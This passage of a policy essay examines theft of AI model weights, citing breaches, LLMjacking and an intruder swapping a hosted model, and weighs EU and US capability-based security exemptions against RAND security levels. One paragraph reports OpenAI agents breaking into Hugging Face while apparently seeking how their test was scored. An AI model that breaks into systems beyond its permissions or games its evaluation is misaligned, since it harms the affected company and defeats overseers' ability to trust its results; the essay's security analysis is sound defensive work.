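That probably explains the now common crime of "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal the passwords or digital keys a company uses to reach an AI service, then use the service themselves or resell it. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports findings from Google and its security firm Mandiant that the fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a single day, and reached $1 million at some companies before anyone shut off the access. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and leave the selling to others.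 These criminals could have downloaded a good model for free, but they would have had to pay for the computers to run it.

Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for business customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, a well-known criminal group took account and billing information and digital keys. In the second, intruders reached development machines and took "datasets and other AI-related data". That phrase could include models that customers had tuned, but Greig's account doesn't show that the intruders took any.

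A hacker who broke into the music generator Suno got source code and customer data, according to the OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026). The breach also revealed that Suno had trained its model on millions of copyrighted songs and lyrics taken from sites such as YouTube Music. A similar breach could expose what a national developer is hiding about its training data, even if its model is weak.

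The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are an unusual entry on this list. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to internal datasets and credentials. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the attack, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information on how their test was scored.

### What is missing from the record

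All the known cases of stolen or leaked weights became public because someone published the files or boasted about having them. A spy agency would do neither. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and an owner who does notice may say nothing. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public learned of it only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

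The effect of this secrecy is easy to underestimate. Suppose there have been *N* secret thefts of weights and each had a chance *q* of becoming public by now. Then

*chance that none has become public = (1 − q)ᴺ*

If *q*, the chance that a secret theft becomes public, is 10 percent, ten such thefts would still leave no public trace about 35 percent of the time. The 10 percent is invented, and it may be too high for a competent intelligence service. A public record with no confirmed state theft is therefore weak evidence that states haven't stolen any weights. The record is better evidence about enthusiasts, because they publish what they take.

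The record also provides little evidence about the most sensitive models, because few of them have existed for long. France's agreement with Mistral dates from December 2025, and South Korea's first defence versions of A.X K1 date from mid-2026. Three confirmed cases and one disputed claim are too few to estimate how often such thefts happen. They can only show that someone has at some point wanted a given kind of model.

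### What each kind of thief has gone after

Enthusiasts have shown the clearest interest in general models below the frontier. They spread LLaMA and Miqu, and users of both seem mainly to have wanted a better model than they could otherwise get for free. 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* describes political activists, hackers opposed to AI-generated art, who planted malicious code in an add-on for a popular image program. They targeted users' passwords rather than the models, which anyone could already download. The Suno hacker may have held similar views, but the motive isn't known.

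The evidence suggests that criminals have taken specialised models that come with private data, if FulcrumSec's claims are true. The rest of what they have taken is mostly credentials, customer records and access to other people's AI services. None of the cases here shows a criminal group stealing a mediocre general model in order to run it. The intruder at Prime Intellect wanted a model that didn't refuse and swapped in publicly available weights, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*.

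Commercial rivals have targeted frontier developers. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies distilled Claude, and Ding wanted Google's designs for his own company. No rival in these cases took the weights of a trailing model. The closest case is the market for NovelAI's stolen model, which benefited illustrators and their customers.

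It is harder to tell what leading states would steal. The jury found that Ding meant to benefit China's government, but he was an employee who stole chip and system designs, so his case is little evidence of what Chinese intelligence would choose to take. There is some evidence that China's armed forces have a use for models well below the frontier. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion weights for military intelligence work. They did not have to steal it, which fits the sceptical view of general models. No public case settles whether the same institutions would steal a foreign defence ministry's fine-tuned model for what it had learned.

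There is no record of a lagging state stealing a model. In theory, these states have the strongest reason to want one that is good but not the best, and Chinese demand for NovelAI's model in 2022 shows that such a model can attract users in a country without alternatives. But those users were private citizens, and the governments that have since wanted their own model have mostly started from free ones.

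## Whether security should be set by a model's present capability

The record of thefts is too thin for governments to use it to decide how much to spend on guarding their models, so they need some other rule. Independent experts drafted one for the European Union, and American officials wrote another. Under both, a model's weights are exempt from the security or export rules if the model is weaker than the best one that anyone can download.

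### The European exemption

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to protect a model against theft until they publish or delete its weights. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that is available for download (full text reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*).

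Most national models wouldn't need the exemption, because the security commitment covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly those with capabilities near the frontier. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ mathematical operations. A standard estimate is

*training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens*

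For the larger Apertus model, that gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the line.

Developers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. A signatory tells the EU's AI Office which attackers it means to keep out and how, and the office can assess whether it complies. But the exemption doesn't name any tests for deciding whether one model is inferior to another, and the answer can depend on the test. On Mistral's own figures, Large 4 narrowly led the free models at command-line work but trailed two of them at defensive security. Shortly before releasing Large 4, Mistral could have argued either that it was inferior or that it wasn't. The European Commission says signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could settle such questions.

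A developer that loses the exemption needs much stronger security, because it has to plan for insiders and for outside groups about as capable as the crime syndicates that SL3 is meant to stop.

### The American open-weight test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, with exceptions for some allied countries. The US government rescinded the rule in May 2025 (Kurosaki, *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, 2026), the same month companies were due to start complying.

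A closed model needed a licence only if its training used at least as many operations as this threshold:

*threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and F*

Here *F* is the number of operations that the most efficient published methods require to match the best published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that this let the threshold "float upwards" as better open models appeared. It couldn't fall, because the rule didn't let *F* decrease when training methods improved. Exporters could classify their own models, using official guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Department of Energy, or ask the bureau to decide.

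The rule also applied to foreign models above the threshold if their developers had trained them on chips subject to American export law. That would have included national models trained on Nvidia chips if any had been large enough.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that, because anyone can get the best open model, people who threaten American security "will have no incentive to divert the model weights of less powerful closed models". This is the sceptics' argument, but it holds only for thieves who want general ability.

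Counting operations is also a rough test of capability. Suppose *F* is 3 × 10²⁶. A laboratory that wastefully used 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model worse than the free ones would need a licence, while one that used a secret method to beat every free model with 2 × 10²⁶ would not. The bureau called computing power a reasonable proxy and said it would consider better measures. Computing power is much more practical to use than capability because developers decide how much of it to use before training starts. They therefore know early whether a model will need a licence, whereas they can't know its capabilities until it exists.

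### Three models put to the tests

| Model | EU Code | US rule | Right answer about theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published national model | No duty to guard the weights | No licence | Yes |
| Unreleased larger checkpoint | Exempt while weaker than the best downloadable model | No licence below the threshold | Usually, but the warning may come too late |
| Weak fine-tune trained on defence data | Exempt | No licence | No |

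Nobody can steal a published model such as Apertus, because it is already public. Its users still have to watch for tampering, which RAND treats as a separate problem from theft. A hospital that runs Apertus can easily check whether its copy is intact by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the original's.

The European test works well for an unreleased larger checkpoint at any given moment. The Code compares individual versions of a model, so a developer can't exempt a strong private version by pointing to a weak one. The exemption is sensible as long as the checkpoint trails the best free model.

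Basing security on present capability creates a timing problem, because every model is worse than the free ones when its training begins, and one that ends up ahead must lose its exemption at some point. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mistral's Large 4 went from well behind GLM-5.3 to just ahead of it in the three weeks after its preview opened. If that benchmark had been the test, Mistral would have lost the exemption during those weeks, and the duty would have ended again when it published the weights. No company can introduce SL3 between those two events.

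The Code partly addresses this. Signatories must consider a model's "current and expected capabilities" when they decide which attackers to guard against, and they may add protection in stages as the model improves. But weaker models are exempt from the commitment that contains these provisions, so a developer could read the exemption as permission to wait.

Both tests fail on the fine-tuned model. Suppose a ministry trains a free model with 70 billion weights on three passes through 10,000 secret reports of 1,000 tokens each. By the formula above, that takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The American rule left models derived from published ones uncontrolled unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the training total, whichever was higher. The ministry could have done about two million times as much training without needing a licence. The bureau wanted to spare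 people who adapt open models for useful purposes, such as the small firms behind many good translation tools, but it couldn't tell their work from the ministry's by counting operations.

The Code addresses large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the American rule dealt with exports. Neither was written to protect a ministry's files. Their exemptions are a problem only if a government treats them as advice that a weak model needs no guarding.

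### Whether other laws fill the gap

Secrecy rules generally protect information whatever form it takes. If a ministry accepts that its model may have memorised secret reports, it should therefore guard the weights as it guards the reports, however poor the model is. RAND's security levels fit this approach. SL3 includes the American standard for sensitive but unclassified information held by contractors, and SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence.

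This works only if someone decides that the weights contain secrets. A weights file looks like software, and opening it doesn't reveal any report the model was trained on. An official who doesn't know that models can memorise training data may well store the file with the ministry's other programs and copy it to every office that needs it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to secure personal data in proportion to the risk. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that whether it is depends on how likely someone is to extract the data. A model that a hospital has fine-tuned on patient records could therefore need protection even if it is far behind the frontier. But the regulation doesn't apply to national security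 work, and it covers only personal data, so it wouldn't protect technical details such as the range of a radar.

The border agency's visa model could fall outside all of these rules. It is weak, it may reveal no secret document, and careful training could keep applicants' details out of its weights. A smuggler would still want a copy to practise on. The agency has to protect the model for the same reason that a tax office doesn't publish how it picks returns to audit, even though no test of capability or content would show that need.

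International law gives a victim little help after a theft. Kurosaki explains that France and the African Union regard any unauthorised access to a country's computer systems as a violation of its sovereignty, while Japan and most Western states require some effect, such as physical damage or loss of function. Copying a model's weights has no such effect, since the original keeps working. A government that takes the second view would therefore struggle to call the theft unlawful and justify countermeasures.

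Kurosaki suggests that a state's own export controls on weights are evidence that losing them would do more than trivial harm. That may hold for frontier models. But the United States deliberately left weaker closed models out of its export control rule, which is evidence that losing a trailing national model's weights would do no more than trivial harm.

### One standard for the whole institution

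A government could avoid having to sort models by protecting everything at an institute to the same high level. RAND's work provides a good argument for this. A well-guarded set of weights is still exposed if a less secure copy exists elsewhere, and strong protection against hackers doesn't make up for weak protection against people who walk in. With one standard, nobody has to notice in time that a particular file has become sensitive.

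The burden depends on the security level. The middle column below gives examples from RAND's benchmarks, and the last column gives their likely effect on a public research institute.

| Level | Examples of what it requires | Likely effect on a public institute |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops; hardware login keys; guarded data centres; outside security reviews | Some inconvenience; mostly good practice anyway |
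| SL3 | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive steps; an insider-threat programme; an elite outside team that tests the defences | Researchers lose free use of the files; students and visitors need supervision |
| SL4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; occasional integrity tests of staff; leak prevention placed above other goals | Open collaboration on the weights becomes very difficult |
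| SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers of security | The institute works like an intelligence agency |

The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is limited to the low tens of people, while others thought that unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND expects SL4 to sacrifice much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it.

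These were mostly experts on companies and governments, and putting leak prevention above other goals would probably hurt a university more. The Apertus team published its intermediate checkpoints and training code so that outsiders could study them. An institute that puts leak prevention first can't easily work that way, and it would be giving up openness to protect files it intends to give away.

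SL2 is a reasonable standard for a whole institute. It would protect staff records and passwords as well as models, and the basic systems it requires make later improvements easier. An institute-wide standard of SL3 or above is hard to justify if all the institute's models are public or soon will be.

### Protection file by file

The alternative is to protect each file according to what it contains and who relies on it. Under this approach, a public model needs only a check against tampering, a private model that trails the free ones needs the ordinary protection of SL2, and a fine-tune needs at least as much protection as the most secret document in its training data. This sets the right level of protection in all three cases above.

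Applying SL3 procedures only to the sensitive project can also be much cheaper. Suppose an institute has 200 researchers, ten of whom work on a defence model, and the procedures take up a tenth of the working time of everyone they cover. Covering the whole institute would take 20 person-years annually, and covering only the defence team would take one. The institute would have to buy a separate set of machines out of the savings, but 19 person-years of salary annually is a large budget for that.

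The savings depend on careful labelling. When an engineer compresses a secret model or merges it with another, the new file should inherit the label. The model's answers should inherit it too if someone plans to train another model on them. An institute also has to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, or it can't know which files to label.

Security labels also tend to become stricter. If training on one secret report makes a whole model secret, officials will soon have a large number of secret models, many of which retain nothing important. A ministry could lower a model's label after its own specialists fail to extract anything, but thieves may use better methods later. It would be safer to keep the label on models trained on intelligence reports, but a good test is probably enough to justify lowering it for models trained on maintenance manuals.

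The open and secret machines must also have separate administrators and login systems. Otherwise, an intruder can reach the secret machines through the open ones. An institute with a single small computing team may not be able to keep the two apart, and would do better to leave the secret training to the ministry.

### Security built ahead of capability

A capability test can reveal the need for stronger security only when it is already late to start work on it, so some security has to be in place before then. RAND generally advises organisations to implement one security level properly before spending on the next, but says those that need to move up several levels within a few years should start immediately on the measures that take longest.

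Whether an early start pays depends on how much it saves later. Let *E* be the extra cost of including a measure now, *R* the cost of adding it afterwards, and *p* the chance that the programme will ever need it. Ignoring the cost of delay, building early is worthwhile if

*E < p × R*

Suppose an isolated hall costs $2 million to include in a new data centre but $30 million to add to a finished one, and the programme has a 10 percent chance of needing it. Building the hall at the start is worthwhile because the expected saving is $3 million, which exceeds the $2 million cost. But if guards and staff vetting cost $3 million a year and the institute starts three years early, it spends $9 million and saves almost nothing, because it can hire guards when it needs them. These figures are invented, but a government could replace them with quotes from its own builders.

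Under the European Code, signatories describe how they expect to develop a model over the next six months and what security they intend to add. Six months is enough to buy login keys and tighten access, but RAND's urgent basics alone take about a year. A national programme that hopes to surpass the free models would need to plan at least two years ahead, and it can use its chip orders to do so.

### Whether the money belongs with frontier developers

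Some would spend very little on securing models that trail the frontier. A state would gain more from stealing the best American model than from stealing any trailing one, and the American companies cannot yet keep out the most capable states. On this view, a security engineer with experience defending against state hackers does far more good at a frontier company than at a national laboratory whose model is worse than one anyone can download for free.

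This argument draws heavily on *AI Security Priorities*, though the paper doesn't compare frontier companies with national laboratories. Drawing on more than 20 experts, it recommends that governments share secret intelligence with the few private developers at the frontier and invest in protections the companies can't justify commercially. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to frontier laboratories and would benefit from such spending. The paper discloses this interest, and the case for guarding the most dangerous models first doesn't depend on it.

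The argument for securing frontier models first is strong when they and trailing models draw on the same limited resource. Few people have defended a network against a leading intelligence service, and an allied government's counterintelligence officers can watch only so many targets. Money is harder to move. If the Swiss parliament cut the security budget of its supercomputing centre, the savings would be unlikely to go to Anthropic. A defence ministry also has to guard its own secrets wherever it keeps them, and better security at a San Francisco lab won't protect a model in Seoul that has memorised Korean intelligence reports.

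Some security spending would help both national laboratories and frontier companies. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a public library of security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective project, and it would be more useful to a small institute than to OpenAI. The paper also gives high priority to tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights and to confidential computing, which protects weights while a model is running. These are expensive to develop but could become products that anyone can buy. A national laboratory with nothing worth stealing yet can let the frontier companies and their governments pay for that work, and buy the results if its own models ever need them.
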